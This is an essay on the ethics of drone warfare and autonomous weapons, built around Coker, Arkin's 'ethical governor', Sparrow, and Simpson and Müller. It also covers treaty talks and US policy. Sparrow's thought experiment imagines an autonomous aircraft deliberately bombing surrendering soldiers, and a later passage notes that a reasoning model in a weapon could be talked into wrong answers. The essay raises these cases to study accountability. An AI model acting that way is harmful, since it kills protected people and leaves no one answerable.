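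However, seeing the victim does not guarantee mercy. Bellini (2026), in *Russian drone pilot had 15 seconds*, reported on footage from an FPV drone in Ukraine. The pilot had fifteen seconds to look at a young civilian, then struck. We cannot tell from one video how common this is. Mariia, too, still felt contempt for the invaders after viewing them up close. How a pilot has learned to think of the people on the screen may matter more than how far away they are.

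Russian military channels celebrated that footage as the "elimination" of enemy forces until independent monitors realised who the target was. Coker's worry about society's revulsion has more force here than his worry about the crew. Campo complains that the public judges drone warfare from clips of five to thirty seconds, sometimes set to music, which leave out the hours of watching beforehand and the voices of troops asking for help. Drone warfare is probably more like a video game for the people who watch these clips than for the crews.

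Pictures can also have the opposite effect. Hanson's review also covered Robert Neer's history of napalm, which describes how photographs of burned Vietnamese children, above all of Kim Phúc, turned the weapon into a symbol of barbarity. The airmen who dropped it had been well above the flames, but the public's revulsion depended on what the photographs showed and whom they led people to pity, not on how close the airmen were.

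The philosopher Daniel Statman rejects the moral alarm altogether. In *Drones and Robots* (2018), he argues that drone campaigns seem much more humane than the grand battles of the past, which caused enormous casualties. Drones also make it easier to direct defensive force at the people responsible for a threat. A drone operator can wait for the man who planned an attack, whereas in a mass battle conscripts with little say in the war kill one another by the thousand.

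Whether this is right depends on what the drone replaces. Drones save lives if the alternative was an invasion, but they add deaths if no government would have risked its soldiers for that target. In the second case, Coker's fear that painless war comes too easily is reasonable. By December 2025, US strikes on alleged drug boats in the Caribbean had killed more than 80 people at very little risk to American forces. Both drones and crewed aircraft carried out the strikes, so the temptation seems to lie in having an enemy who cannot hit back, whether or not there is a pilot on board.

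The war in Ukraine fits Statman's hopes poorly. Drones there increasingly do the work of tanks, artillery and snipers within a grand battle, rather than replacing it. Some of the pilots Terajima interviewed had watched about ten Russian soldiers die every day. Most of those soldiers were no more responsible for the war than conscripts were for earlier wars.

### How much has war changed?

Weale was plainly wrong to call drones a "curiosity", since they now dominate the front in the largest European war since 1945. The sociologist Anthony King has more recently defended his broader view, that war remains recognisably human despite new devices. In his book on AI and war, King answers the many scholars who expect machines to take over strategy or combat, and he bases his argument on what American, British and Israeli forces have actually done with AI.

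King finds that much of the case for automation rests on simulations. The program that beat a human pilot 5–0 in the AlphaDogfight trials had exact data on its opponent's position at every moment, and it often took head-on shots that pilots are trained to avoid. Information in war is never that perfect, and the enemy tries to corrupt the data. King argues that in Ukraine AI has become crucial for sifting intelligence and finding targets, but President Zelensky, his generals and their subordinates still make the decisions. King rightly calls his findings provisional, as AI has improved a great deal since the events he describes.

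But people can be central to war and still be far from the killing. King sees the biggest change in organisation. Programmers and data scientists from private companies now work inside military headquarters and keep revising the software during operations. They are indispensable, and some of them may help to select targets without ever seeing a strike, whereas the drone pilots Coker worried about do see the strikes they carry out.

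King also describes a 2023 trial in California in which one person oversaw ninety-seven drones as they attacked a target and could call them off. That person was in control, in King's sense, but nobody can give ninety-seven aircraft the attention that a Reaper crew gives to one. That attention led Campo's twenty-two to hold their fire.

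## Whether a robot can be a moral agent

A drone pilot still decides whether to fire, but an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Any restraint at that moment has to come from the machine, and Coker didn't think a machine could provide it. In *Warrior Geeks* he argued against Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology who thinks robots could one day behave better in battle than soldiers do.

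### Arkin's case against the human soldier

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin relied most on a US Army survey of soldiers and Marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent admitted needlessly hitting or kicking civilians or damaging their property. Seventeen per cent thought troops should treat all civilians as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian. Very angry troops were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians, and those who had lost a team member committed more violations.

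A robot doesn't get angry or want to avenge dead friends. Like a distant drone crew, it can wait when it is unsure of a target, and a commander can accept losing it. Arkin adds that people under stress distort new information to fit what they already expect, which may have contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He expects robots to be better than people, though not perfect.

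This works best for atrocities that start with the soldier. Arkin's list of causes also includes unclear orders, weak leadership and pressure for a high body count, which a robot would not fix. Some soldiers will refuse if a government wants them to kill civilians, but a robot with altered rules will not. Arkin also cites a Second World War claim that only about 15 per cent of men fired at the enemy in battle, though historians have since doubted the figure. He treats this reluctance as an obstacle to turning men into soldiers, while Coker might have seen it as mercy.

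### How the programmed conscience would work

Arkin calls his programmed conscience an "ethical governor", after the device that kept steam engines within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out. In a chapter for UNODA (2017), the UN's disarmament office, he explained that the governor applies prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and an obligation from a human commander.

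The governor turns sensor readings into simple statements, for example that the target is an enemy convoy or that a hospital stands nearby. It blocks the attack if those statements match any prohibition, or if no commander has told it to attack targets of this kind. Otherwise, it searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that should destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. The more important the target, the more harm it may allow, on a scale people set beforehand.

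Arkin's team tested this on a simulated aircraft. When the aircraft found enemy troops at a funeral, the governor stopped the attack because the cemetery counted as protected cultural property. When it found a convoy close to a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi, the governor selected a release point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The team used invented weapon data and assumed that the aircraft could already recognise what it saw.

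Sparrow (2016) points out in *Robots and respect* that a robot hunting armed men would have to tell a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella. It would also have to notice unarmed people nearby, including children, to work out how many of them an attack might kill.

### Coker's reply

According to Bousquet's account in Global Policy, Coker holds that moral agency belongs to embodied creatures and depends on emotion, empathy and imagination, which no AI of 2013 could begin to emulate. Presumably, someone who can be wounded knows what a wound is like. Emotion makes that knowledge matter to him, and empathy extends it to the enemy. Imagination lets him picture what the enemy is about to do, or how he himself will see the killing in ten years.

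Coker then argues that some choices have no single right answer that a rule could identify. Jean-Paul Sartre gave the example of a student in wartime France who could either join the Free French or stay with his mother, who had nobody else. No principle settled the matter, so he had to choose. Coker borrows Sartre's phrase that we are "condemned to be free" to explain why people must own such choices (p. 182). A governor that classifies an attack as permissible does not commit itself to the decision and will not regret it later.

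Suppose a man walks out of a ruined house at dusk with one hand holding a rifle above his head and the other inside his coat. He may be surrendering or reaching for a grenade.

Arkin's robot would compare its certainty that the man has surrendered with a threshold. If the certainty is high enough, the robot reclassifies him as a non-combatant and calls for troops to take him prisoner. Otherwise, it can move closer and wait, because the grenade can only destroy a machine. A frightened nineteen-year-old soldier might well shoot, so on these facts Arkin has the better case.

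Suppose a robot faces a man who is holding a grenade but may be surrendering, and two wounded soldiers lie behind the robot, within reach of the blast. Waiting may kill them, and firing may kill a man who is giving up. The robot will apply the threshold for firing that it was given. Coker's soldier has to look at the man, guess his intention and decide, and afterwards he is the person who killed a prisoner or let his friends die. But whoever set the robot's threshold also made a choice, earlier and without ever seeing the man, and should answer for it.

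Sparrow doubts that robots could handle even clearer cases. An electronic "surrender beacon" might help soldiers who are able to switch one on, but to a sensor an unconscious man can look much like one lying in ambush. Sparrow also argues that a robot that can't answer hard moral questions can't be relied on to refer them to a human, because recognising such a question takes as much judgement as answering it.

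### Actors, not agents

By 2018 Coker had accepted much of Arkin's case against soldiers, but he doubted that machines would be the remedy. He borrowed the philosopher Daniel Dennett's warning against mistaking competence for comprehension. For example, a smart lift adjusts its speed to keep passengers comfortable without knowing what comfort is. Coker thought a robot could be extremely dangerous without being clever if someone gave it authority over life and death. He suggested that the real danger might lie in handing key decisions to machines "not nearly as intelligent as ourselves".

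This objection is more practical than the one about bodies because it depends only on whether the machine misunderstands what is in front of it, which engineers can test. It also gets weaker as machines improve, and Dennett himself thought that comprehension comes in degrees and grows out of competence.

Coker moved further towards Arkin's position in *War and the coming of Artificial Intelligence*, an undated note for the Torino World Affairs Institute. He granted that autonomous weapons would probably outperform people where "bounded morality" applies, meaning morality specific to a situation. He mentions Israel's Harpy drone, which loiters in the sky and destroys radars without human approval. Although the target is equipment that can't surrender, the people operating it can.

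Coker called robots actors rather than agents because they have no drive to survive and don't ask what a war is about or whether it is worth dying for. He also called them logical but not rational, since they make the same decision over and over. A rational person weighs one good against another, such as winning against treating prisoners properly, and refuses to act against his conscience.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of War*, Coker (2019) argued that war would remain "the human thing" until machines became self-conscious. His later chapter in *Thinking about the future of war* concludes that AI will change war's character but will not change its nature for many years.

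Over the years, Coker required a moral agent to have a feeling body, comprehension, purposes and self-consciousness. It is possible to have some of these without the others. A dog has a body and feelings, but people don't hold it morally responsible for what it does. A self-conscious machine might have no empathy. Each of the four may be necessary for moral agency, but none is quite the same thing.

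### Who answers for the killing?

Coker's argument doesn't prove that a robot could never be a moral agent. It relies partly on what AI could do in 2013 and partly on consciousness, which he admitted nobody understands. He makes a much better case that people must answer for what robots do now.

Arkin hardly disputes this. He says he does not use "autonomy" in the philosophical sense of having free will, and in the chapter for UNODA he wrote that such systems were unlikely to be moral agents any time soon. He promises fewer wrongful deaths, which a robot could deliver without being a moral agent. To refute Arkin, Coker needs the further premise that a killing is wrong if no moral agent decided on it, even when fewer innocent people die as a result.

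An argument about responsibility might supply that premise. In 2007 Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. He asked whom we should try for the war crime. The designers built a machine to learn things they couldn't foresee, the commander didn't order the attack, and the machine can't be punished. Sparrow concluded that nobody could fairly be held responsible, so armies should not use such weapons.

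In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) reply with the case of child soldiers. A child may not be fully responsible for a killing, but Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in Uganda, certainly is. Anyone who hands a weapon to someone unfit to judge its use is responsible for the result. They think the same holds for robots.

Simpson and Müller accept that some deaths might be nobody's fault, and they use a bridge as an example. Engineers build it to a required standard, an official inspects it and drivers respect the weight limit. If a once-in-300-years flood then destroys it, people may die without anyone being to blame. In the same way, a properly built robot might kill one civilian for every hundred combatants and leave nobody blameworthy. Simpson and Müller favour regulating such robots rather than banning them, provided that the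 robots put civilians at less risk than an all-human army would and that the risk is as low as technology allows.

This meets Coker's demand that someone choose, because a public authority has to decide how much error it will accept. But an army may not be able to show that it has met the conditions. If the robot in the illustration mistakes the surrendering man for an attacker and kills him, it will probably record a dead combatant. The mistake would make the robot look more accurate than it is, and only an investigation on the ground would reveal the error.

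Sparrow also rejects the conduct of human armies as a moral standard. If most soldiers kill three civilians for every ten combatants, that does not excuse a soldier who negligently kills two. This argument is persuasive about blame, but less so as advice to a government choosing between two forces, because an additional civilian death is the same loss whoever is at fault.

### Does a robot show disrespect?

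In a 2016 article, Sparrow concedes to Arkin that at sea, in the air and against tanks or artillery, robots may become better than people at telling military targets from civilian ones. He still thinks it is wrong to send them to kill human beings, and he tries to explain why using the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person. When a robot picks the target, nobody has considered whether that particular person should live or die.

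The objection is strongest if the robot itself does the killing. If it is only a tool, the relationship that matters is between the commander who launched it and the people it kills. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates doesn't know his victims either, and few people think that alone makes the missile illegitimate.

This is awkward for Coker, because the more firmly he denies that robots are agents, the more they resemble complicated missiles and the weaker this version of the objection becomes.

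Sparrow falls back on convention. Mutilating a corpse causes no pain, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt. What counts as mutilation varies between societies, yet the duty to respect the dead is real. He takes public hostility to killer robots as evidence that people see them as a way of treating enemies like vermin, and he thinks this is enough to justify a ban.

Simpson and Müller expect the revulsion to fade with familiarity, as it did with artillery and supermarket self-checkouts. They may be right, but familiarity doesn't always make people more accepting. Armies used gas on a huge scale in the First World War, and states prohibited it afterwards. Public feeling can support a ban while it lasts, but it's a weak basis for claiming that robot killing would be wrong in any society.

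### Coker's forecasts

In *The Coming of ‘Killer Robots’* (May 2013), Coker called progress in robotics "painfully slow". A US Army study had predicted that robots would be running and walking on the battlefield by 2020, and another expected autonomous robots to be fully integrated there by 2025. Coker said neither would happen for some time. He was right about the running and walking. But unmanned weapons still changed war quickly, because small drones flown by human pilots were enough to do so.

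He also bet that computers would be able to think for themselves and share their thoughts with us within thirty years, "possibly earlier than that". By late 2026 AI models could discuss a moral dilemma in ordinary language, prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, and finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If that counts as thinking, Coker won his bet more than sixteen years early, but if he meant conscious thought, nobody knows how to tell whether he won. Either way, his 2013 bet looks better than his 2018 remark that machines able to think for themselves were "a long way off".

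The newer models also weaken his distinction between logic and rationality. *Claude's new constitution*, which the AI company Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its general-access models, mostly gives reasons for acting in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. A model that can weigh reasons is not limited to applying a fixed rule. It could compare the risk to the wounded soldiers with the risk of killing a man who is surrendering, and explain its answer. This also partly answers Sparrow's complaint that Arkin's governor reduces ethics to a neat hierarchy of rules.

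It doesn't show that the model feels anything or could bear blame, and it doesn't help a camera detect what is inside a coat. It also has a drawback in a weapon. Engineers can list a governor's prohibitions and check them one by one, but a model that weighs reasons may weigh them badly or be talked into the wrong answer. Anthropic tells Claude generally to put human oversight ahead of its other aims for now, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. This is close to Coker's own position that the machine may advise but people remain responsible.

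### Treaty talks and American policy

States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. At its review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a page by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, gives the count at the halfway point.

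In the early hours of 21 November, the conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", not to negotiate legally binding rules on autonomous weapons. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and both Russia and the United States worked to weaken the text, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weakened result to opposition from big arms producers. Drafting will continue until 2028, and an expert group will recommend whether the text should be binding, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). Any state can block consensus, so either Russia or the United States could still stop a treaty there.

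The US Defense Department issued a directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and revised it in 2023. Sparrow noted that people disagreed about whether the first version banned autonomous weapons that kill people. The 2023 version did not ban them, but it required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It did not specify when they must exercise that judgment, so an officer could arguably comply by approving the robot's threshold hours before the man walks out of the house.
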